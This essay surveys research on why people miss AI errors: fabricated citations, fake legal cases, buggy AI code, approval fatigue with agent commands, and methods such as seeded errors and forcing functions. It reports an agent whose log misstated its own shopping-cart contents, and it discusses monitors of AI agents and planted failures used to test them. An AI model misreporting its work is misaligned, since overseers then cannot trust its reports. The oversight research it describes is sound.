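Conference reviewers also miss many fabricated references. Three to five experts reviewed each paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, then scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with such references from three language-technology conferences in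 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. In 2026 the organisers of ACL, one of the three, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers.

The discoveries at NeurIPS and ACL depended on a program that looked up every reference, which no reviewer had done. It flagged suspicious references, and people then confirmed them.

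The conference figures count only the fabrications that reviewers missed. ACL says that its reviewers also found many, and that those submissions were rejected, but it gives no number, so we can't calculate what share reviewers catch. Even reasonably diligent reviewers could have missed many. If two of a paper's 50 references are fabricated and three reviewers each look up five at random, there is a 53% chance that nobody picks either of the two.

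Software that checks references also makes mistakes. For *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. (At the main conference in the survey, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.) *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own earlier version, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can make a real identifier look invented. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by subtracting the earlier level of failed matches, so I would trust their rates more than a raw count of flagged references.

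Looking up a title by hand is also becoming less reliable. When published papers cite a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar can list that work as a separate entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. A reviewer who searches for one of the titles will find an entry that seems to confirm the work exists.

### Fake cases in court

Lawyers have a strong reason to check the other side's citations, because showing that a cited case does not exist damages the other side's argument. A conference reviewer gains almost nothing by looking up a reference.

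Opposing lawyers sometimes find fake citations. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that six cases in the opening brief did not exist. The defendant's side blamed citation and formatting errors and cited more fake cases, bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23 fake citations. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, found 22 instances in about a month in which courts or opposing parties had discovered non-existent cases in filings.

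Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases in November 2026, which Charlotin thinks is not many, all things considered. A British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these litigants have trouble checking AI's work because they have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case.

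The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the database contains only errors that somebody noticed, and the errors may be getting harder to notice. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert 2026). A quick search exposes a case that doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a statement about it is false.

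In a Delaware dispute described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the second kind of error survived a correction. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a new version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

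The same problem occurs in science, where Zhao and colleagues believe that real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and much harder to detect. Software that only checks whether references exist would miss all of these mismatches, and a reviewer who sees that a list has passed such a check may feel even less need to open the sources.

### Code and commands

Programmers who use AI also have to find errors in work that looks finished. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% said an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards.

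This is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey counted developers rather than bugs, and most experienced programmers have presumably approved a colleague's faulty code at some point. The survey doesn't show whether AI-written code has more defects than human-written code, or has them in different places. To find out, researchers would need to have people review AI and human solutions to the same tasks, then record which defects the reviewers missed in each.

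Developers who said they read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. They may be better reviewers or just have a higher opinion of their own work. Careful reading also takes time. Latif and colleagues observed and interviewed another 14 developers, who said checking took up much of the time that AI had saved them.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

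Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers aren't paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of commands.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is much more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor, summarises such a test by Anthropic, in which testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143 (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

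Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why fresh testers let five out of six dangerous commands through. They may have clicked without reading the command, or read it without seeing the danger. Anthropic used its comparison of people with the classifier to justify letting the classifier decide by default, so it had a stake in the result. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by how Anthropic presented the results.

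Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its commands. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve commands by reflex, which would be a good example of people checking habitually in one place and not in another. But people also reject plans because they would rather do the work another way, so the difference in rejection rates is a poor measure of how many errors they catch in each.

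### Noticing an error and letting it stand

Some experiments show reviewers exactly where an error might be. The largest of these is *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with values that an AI had extracted from the tables. They could accept each value or flag it as wrong, and some also had to type in the right value whenever they flagged one.

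People who had to type in the right number made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. The extra step makes it harder to correct errors, which is what the reviewer is there to do. Someone who merely suspects an error also has to work out the right number before they can report it. Some may have seen an error and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble. Others may have looked less closely from the start because they knew that finding an error would mean extra work.

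Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, with sceptics catching more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three values were all right or all wrong. The lack of effect from early errors is surprising because, in the experiment with the simulated life-support system, students who saw the aid fail at the start were much less likely to make an error by following it later. But those students had to run the system, and may have cared more about a failure than people reading emissions tables did.

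In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They labelled the mark as coming from either a person or an AI. The experts could revise the mark, and the researchers measured how far the revised mark still was from an objective rating.

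When a mark was too harsh, experts left an error 22% larger if the mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. For example, they would leave it about 6 points too low instead of 5. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

The experts credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when it marked harshly, rather than simply deferring to machines. This statistically accounts for more than half of the effect. They may have taken strictness as a sign of competence. If a school had teachers check AI marking, the teachers might correct overly generous marks as well as they always had, but leave more of the error in overly harsh marks uncorrected.

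Fluent writing may also discourage correction. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. When they weren't told who wrote the text, the researchers made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones and found the AI's more readable. Once they knew the source, the difference largely disappeared. The experiment measured edits, not errors, and the AI's abstracts may have needed less work, since other experts accepted both kinds about equally often.

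Requiring people to check AI output does not guarantee that they value checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try an AI tool for literature reviews that requires the user to approve each stage. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Participants had used the tool for only about 15 minutes, and the study did not measure whether they would have caught a mistake.

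### Watching an agent work

An agent's work is harder to check than a single value, because an error can be in any of dozens of steps or can be something the agent failed to do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running log of its actions with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

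In the first study, people supervised the agent after giving it three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding runs that had technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

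People let mistakes through in different ways. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log reported three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. The log came from the system being checked, as did the positions that the officers of the Royal Majesty plotted on their chart. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

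The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People judged finished tasks, some of which had wrong answers, and could always open the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 minutes |

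Each summary came with different tasks, and each percentage is based on about two dozen judgements, so the ranking is only suggestive. People's written explanations are more useful, and those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's approach seemed reasonable. It usually was, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps, and a flowchart doesn't show that kind of mistake.

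In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Each participant used each display to judge four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
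| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the second row follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.)

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected with the original display. With the new display, people caught errors faster but caught no more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible, because a requirement got a tick if the agent recorded that it had met it, even when that record was wrong. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in detection. The increase in false confidence is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

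The third study also offers rare evidence of where people check. Nine of the 12 participants checked the agent's arithmetic and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but people missed errors elsewhere in the process. Arithmetic is a sensible place to start because it has a clear right answer and takes seconds to check. However, computers seldom add incorrectly, and a correctly added total is still wrong if it relies on an estimated ticket price. Participants had much more trouble judging whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

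Of these detection experiments, only this one compares the parts of an output that people checked with the parts where they missed errors, and it does so through observations from the sessions, without counting the errors caught in each part. The experiments with emissions values, marks and dangerous commands measure how often people catch one kind of error once it is in front of them. The audits of references cover a part that people neglect, but they don't show how many errors the same reviewers caught in the papers' arguments. It is therefore plausible that people catch a smaller share of AI errors in references than in the text they read closely, but this has not been measured.

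## Getting neglected places checked

An employer who suspects that reviewers neglect a report's references can ask them to check the references. How the employer asks makes a difference, and software researchers have compared several ways of asking.

### Checklists and assigned reading

A checklist reminds people to look for things they would otherwise forget. It seemed to work well in the lung-scan experiment, where radiologists whose checklist mentioned breast tumours rarely missed the tumour that most others overlooked. However, *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found that people who inspected code with a checklist detected no more defects than people who read it in their own way.

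People can tick a checklist item without looking, which Dismukes and Berman found to be among the most common checklist lapses in airline cockpits. In the 1990s, Victor Basili and colleagues developed perspective-based reading, which makes this harder. Several reviewers read a requirements document, which describes what a program must do, and each takes the role of someone who will depend on the document. The tester writes a test for every requirement, the designer drafts a design, and the user writes a manual. Each reviewer also answers set questions, such as whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result, which is a question for the tester. A tester who skips a requirement ends up without a test for it, so the omission is easy to see.

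In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried the method with NASA software developers, 12 in 1994 and 14 in 1995. The researchers planted defects in documents about everyday systems (a cash machine and a parking garage) and about NASA's flight software. The developers read one document of each kind with NASA's usual method, and on a later day read the others from an assigned perspective. They worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results as if they had worked in teams of three.

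| Share of planted defects found by a team | Usual method | Assigned perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, flight software | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, flight software | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Only the 1995 gains were statistically significant at the 5% level. Everyone used the usual method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people who have just learned a new method can't easily go back to the old one.

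Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, list eight experiments that compared assigned reading with checklists or unguided reading. Five found a benefit from assigned reading, two did not, and one was inconclusive. All three experiments on perspective-based reading found a benefit, compared with only two of the five on a related method in which each reviewer looks for one class of defect.

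Regnell and colleagues then tested whether different perspectives lead people to find different defects. They gave each of 30 students one of three perspectives and found no significant difference in which defects the three groups detected, even though their simulations suggested that 30 students were enough to reveal fairly small differences. If that holds generally, the benefit to teams doesn't come from members finding different errors. It may come from writing a test or a manual, if doing so makes everyone read more closely. That would help more with errors people look at but don't notice than with errors in places they skip.

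It is also unclear whether perspectives are better than a good checklist. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled the available experiments on requirements documents. Teams using perspectives did better than unguided teams but worse than teams with checklists, and there were strong signs of researcher bias. But in an industrial setting, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich found that perspectives uncovered more defects in code than checklists did, and at a lower cost.

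### Asking for security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect from a much simpler instruction. In the experiment, 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code containing two security flaws. One could write a user's password to an error log. The other was the use of MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
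|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen to suit this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The 68% is 28 developers out of 41.)

Asking developers to look for security flaws made a large difference, but adding a checklist had no significant effect. Developers without special instructions often said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on other things, such as code structure. Those who were looking for security flaws and still missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The instruction evidently changed what developers looked for but didn't give them the knowledge to recognise it.

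The effect may be smaller in everyday work. Of the 522 people who opened the online experiment, 357 did not finish it, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. An instruction to look for security flaws also suggests that there are some. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Braz in which many developers who had missed a flaw found it once the researchers told them it was there. The instruction gives no such hint when an employer includes it with every review, and people may come to ignore it.

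### Does directed attention cost detection elsewhere?

A reviewer who spends more time on the references may miss more errors in the argument. Something similar happened in the operating-theatre experiment, where people who had to count instrument movements were much less likely to notice a stray swab. The security experiment can't show whether the instruction made reviewers miss more defects of other kinds, because Braz and colleagues had removed every other defect they could find from the code.

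Studies of document inspection provide more reassuring evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Porter and colleagues, each student looked for one class of defect. According to Regnell and colleagues, these students found more of their assigned defects than other readers did, and about as many of the rest. A repetition with 18 professional developers had the same result. But in another, with 30 students in Italy, assigned reading made no significant difference to how many assigned or unassigned defects the students found.

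Experiments this small could easily fail to detect a modest loss. Readers may also have had more time than a busy reviewer has. In the 1994 NASA experiment, for example, developers had three hours for each document, and only one needed more than two.

Checking neglected places can be worthwhile even if the reviewer then catches fewer errors elsewhere. In the invented example of the long report, the reviewer opened half of the references, which raised the share of errors caught there from about 4% to 38%. Suppose the extra work lowers the share caught in the argument from 68% to 58%. The reviewer still catches more errors in total if the references contain more than about three errors for every ten in the argument.

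### Checks that nobody can predict

An instruction directs reviewers only to places that somebody thought of, but auditors have to look further. International Standard on Auditing 240, which deals with fraud, requires them to include an element of unpredictability in what they test, when, and how much, because employees who know the usual procedures can hide a fraud where the auditors don't look. Auditors might examine an account they would normally skip as too small, or visit a warehouse without warning. The rule also discourages them from repeating last year's plan.

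Predictable checks can leave software errors concentrated in unchecked places, even though most software errors are not attempts to hide anything. If a supplier fixes only the errors that customers report, the remaining errors will increasingly be in parts of the output that customers don't read.

Choosing items at random makes checks unpredictable and gives an estimate of the error rate. If a share r of all items contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 60 items and an error rate of 5%, that chance is 4.6%. A reviewer who checks 60 random items and finds no errors can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n items without an error is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

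The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the items they check. If they notice only a share f, the limit becomes

3 / (n × f).

A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and finds none in 60 items can put the error rate below about 6%. But people faced with dangerous commands from a programming agent stopped only 13.6% of them. A reviewer with that detection rate could find no errors in 60 items even if the error rate were more than a third.

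The limit also applies only to the collection as a whole. If one item in ten is a reference, a random sample of 60 contains about six references. Even if the reviewer notices every error, six clean references can't rule out an error rate of nearly 40% among references. Someone worried about references should sample 60 of them.

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 random items for a 95% chance of including a faulty one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI research choose work at random, by signs of risk such as a lack of human review, or by a combination of the two, and says the signs of risk become more important when failures are rare. Some random checks are still worth keeping because they can reveal errors in unchecked places that reviewers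 wrongly believed were safe. The rule of three, which gives the figure of 3,000 above, applies only to the randomly chosen part of the sample.

### Planting errors on purpose

To use the corrected rule, an employer needs to know what share of errors the reviewer notices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record defects in AI-generated work, including random subsets of it, and note whether each was found during review or only later. Defects found later show some of what the reviewers missed, but the record leaves out defects that nobody ever finds.

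Ordinary work may also contain too few errors to measure detection. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Seeded errors, which are known errors added to the material on purpose, avoid both problems.

Airports routinely seed errors by using software to add pictures of weapons or explosives to the X-ray images of real bags. The software immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that many airports use this system, called threat image projection, to measure screeners' performance. Because real weapons are rare, the system also gives screeners more targets and more feedback than they would otherwise get. In the laboratory, short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped people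 find rare ones but also led to more false alarms. Projection may therefore help screeners catch real weapons too, but a high score on projected images doesn't prove that it does.

The scores have limits even as measurements. A screener who recognises the guns in the software's image library may still miss a new kind of bomb. Individual scores are also imprecise. After 50 projected images, a screener who catches 80% in the long run could easily score between 69% and 91%. The scores also depend on airports reporting their data. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's auditors, charts the percentage of airports that did not report projection data for each year from 2009 to 2014. GAO withheld several kinds of screener test scores, including those for operating X-ray machines, because the data were sensitive or classified or because it had concerns about their reliability.

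Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how an organisation could test its own reviewers with seeded errors. The reviewers should also get sound items, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would appear perfect. In one example, a reviewer catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of sound items, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.6. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items has a standard error of about 0.25, so the result could easily fall anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1. Gan and Gan point out that seeded errors measure detection only of the kinds of error seeded. An employer who has never thought about the references won't plant errors there, so the test won't show whether reviewers catch them.

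Researchers have planted errors in AI output too, mostly in experiments such as the test with dangerous commands. In another experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. People were often highly confident while missing these defects. They ran general checks that could not reveal the defect, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. If an employer tells such people to check more, they may run more of the same uninformative checks.

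AI companies also have staff who review what the companies' own agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), nobody has published a test of how many planted flaws these reviewers catch. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures in records of agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. They propose that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and measure how many both the monitors and the reviewers miss.

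That would measure the whole system but reveal little about how well the staff notice flaws. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week out of an estimated 50 to 100 million, and staff review about 50. A randomly planted flaw would rarely reach a person even if a monitor flagged it, and almost never otherwise. To measure how often the staff notice flaws, the company would also have to plant some among the 50 records they read. At five a week, reaching the 100 faulty cases in Gan and Gan's example would take 20 weeks.

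Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a serious problem for a week-long test, but it matters less when the seeding is permanent, as at airports, because checkers then always work knowing they might be tested.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Seeded errors also help estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds 80% of the seeded errors and 12 real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there are probably about 15 real errors in all, so about 3 remain. With two reviewers who work separately, the same calculation can be done without seeding errors.

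Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 8 of the second reviewer's 10 errors, or 80%. If they found 80% of all the errors too, their 12 imply a total of 15. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, they have found 14 errors between them. The estimated total is 15, so about one remains. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones they catch the next time. Regnell and colleagues describe its use in software inspection. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If the reviewers had shared 7 errors instead of 8, the estimated total would be 17.

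A more serious problem arises when both reviewers skip the same places. In this invented example, neither opens the references.

| | Errors present | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| References | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole report | 35 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The estimate for the whole report is still 15, although it contains 35 errors. The formula uses only what the reviewers found, so errors in a place that neither opens don't change the estimate. Two reviewers with the same training and habits could therefore conclude that one error remains when 21 do.

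The estimate can be too low even if both reviewers read everything. Suppose a report contains ten easy errors and ten hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, 8.5 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then about 14 errors instead of 20, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

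Assigning the reviewers different parts causes the opposite problem. If one reads only the argument and the other only the references, they find no errors in common, and the formula divides by zero. This arrangement covers the most material but is the worst for estimating how many errors remain. An employer can compromise by also assigning one part to both reviewers, but the estimate then applies only to that part.

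### Giving the check to a program

A program can look up every reference in a report, including those no reviewer would open. Such programs found the fabricated references that conference reviewers had missed.

The blog post *What Is Code Review For?* argues that programmers should not rely on people to catch bugs. People get tired, can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time, and overlook bugs they aren't looking for. The post recommends automated tests for logic errors, tools called linters for common mistakes, and scanners for common security problems. If reviewers keep finding the same kind of bug, the team should add a tool or test that catches it. The post argues that this matters more with AI-written code, because a language model doesn't learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague would.

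The security experiment supports much of this. Even among developers who were looking for security flaws, more than a third missed MD5, which a scanner could find by searching for the name. The logged password is harder for a scanner to find, because the scanner has to work out that the logged text can contain a password. Only 46% of these developers found it, which is too few to rely on but much better than none. Similarly, a program can catch references to invented works, but it is harder for it to catch real works that don't support the claim.

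The program also raises false alarms. Suppose 0.4% of references are fabricated, and the program flags all of these along with 2% of the genuine ones. About five out of six flags are then false, and a reviewer who has dismissed five may dismiss the sixth without looking.

People also lose practice at what the program does for them. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that decide how much to spend on keeping reviewers in practice. With the weakest of three automatic checkers, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With the strongest, it caught 99.3% while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because it no longer had its people practise on routine work. These figures come from a model with invented costs. Loss of practice should matter little for looking up titles, which anyone can do, but a good deal for finding security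 flaws.

An automatic check can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a program that has failed may produce the same empty list as one that has found no problems. Gan and Gan therefore recommend regularly testing the program as well as the people. To test a program that checks references, an employer can occasionally add an invented title to the list and see whether the program flags it.

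## Making errors easier to find and harder to wave through

A program can confirm that a cited work exists, but someone still has to open it to see whether it supports the claim. Software can reduce the time and effort this takes by putting the relevant passage beside each claim. In the invented example of the long report, cutting a check from five minutes to one lowers the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.6% to about 0.1%.

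AI has made text much cheaper to produce than to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of fact-checking, some language models wrote pieces of misinformation for about 0.1 cents each. Checking one with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents, and paying a person to do it would cost more.

### When explanations help

In early experiments, people accepted an AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one, though designers had hoped explanations would help people catch more mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, and tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people.

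Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit, which ran through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small or medium ones. Tracing a path through a large maze is much easier than solving it, whereas a small maze takes little effort either way. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than highlighting, and people who got them accepted more wrong exits. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

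People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But in the experiment with emissions tables, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The size of the bonus may matter, or people may respond to a bonus only when they know how to do better.

The mazes were a favourable case because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake. A language model's argument for a false claim may have no visible flaw.

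Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested language-model explanations with 162 people. Participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of these facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three passages found by a keyword search, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

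| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

(The last two rows follow from the groups' overall accuracy and acceptance rates.)

The passages saved time without making people miss more errors. The explanations saved more time, but people who saw them missed most errors. Yet sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was similar in all three groups (d′ of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8). The explanations may have made people more reluctant to reject an answer without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Or people may have followed the explanation, which sometimes contradicted a wrong answer.

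The explanations were also more one-sided than participants knew. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. The result is a good reason to show reviewers evidence instead of an argument for the answer, but it doesn't show how people would respond to an AI prompted to find faults.

Another way to save effort is to show people which answers need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty estimate for a language model's whole answer reported using web search to check 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Estimates for individual tokens did not help people direct their checks toward wrong answers.

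### Deciding before seeing the answer

Even an easy check helps only if the reviewer does it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. They either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

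| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's answer and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on them than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not change. The AI was right on three-quarters of questions, so these figures imply that forcing lowered success on those questions from about 72% to 67%. That would be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

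The evidence here only modestly supports forcing's reputation for being unpopular. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction could end up with a less safe design.

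Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised the share of fully correct choices when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

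Asking reviewers to write their own version of a language model's long plan or draft first would defeat the purpose of using AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked reviewers questions about the AI's plan. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

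People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered what-if questions accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The experiment is therefore a reason to prefer questions about assumptions to what-if questions, but only weak evidence that either kind is better than asking no questions. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if questions more helpful.

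People who decide first are still influenced by the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had made their own assessment moved it, on average, about halfway towards the AI's, whether this improved the assessment or made it worse. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist, but not if the AI has made an obvious mistake.

A reviewer checking references could use a small version of this method by reading the source and writing down its findings before looking at the report's claim about it. This makes it harder to read the expected claim into the source, but it doesn't help with references the reviewer never opens.

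### Answering for the result

In the older automation experiments, telling people to be careful did little. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that instructing students in a simulated cockpit to verify the automated aid made no difference. Training about automation bias reduced the students' commission errors but not their omission errors. Mosier and colleagues (2001) tested professional airline crews and found that neither this training nor on-screen prompts to verify had an effect. Having a second crew member made no difference either, as Skitka and colleagues had found with pairs of students.

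Accountability worked better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their performance on the flight task. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid's information more and made fewer errors than those who were not held accountable. Accountability for speed or for keeping a marker on target did not have this benefit.

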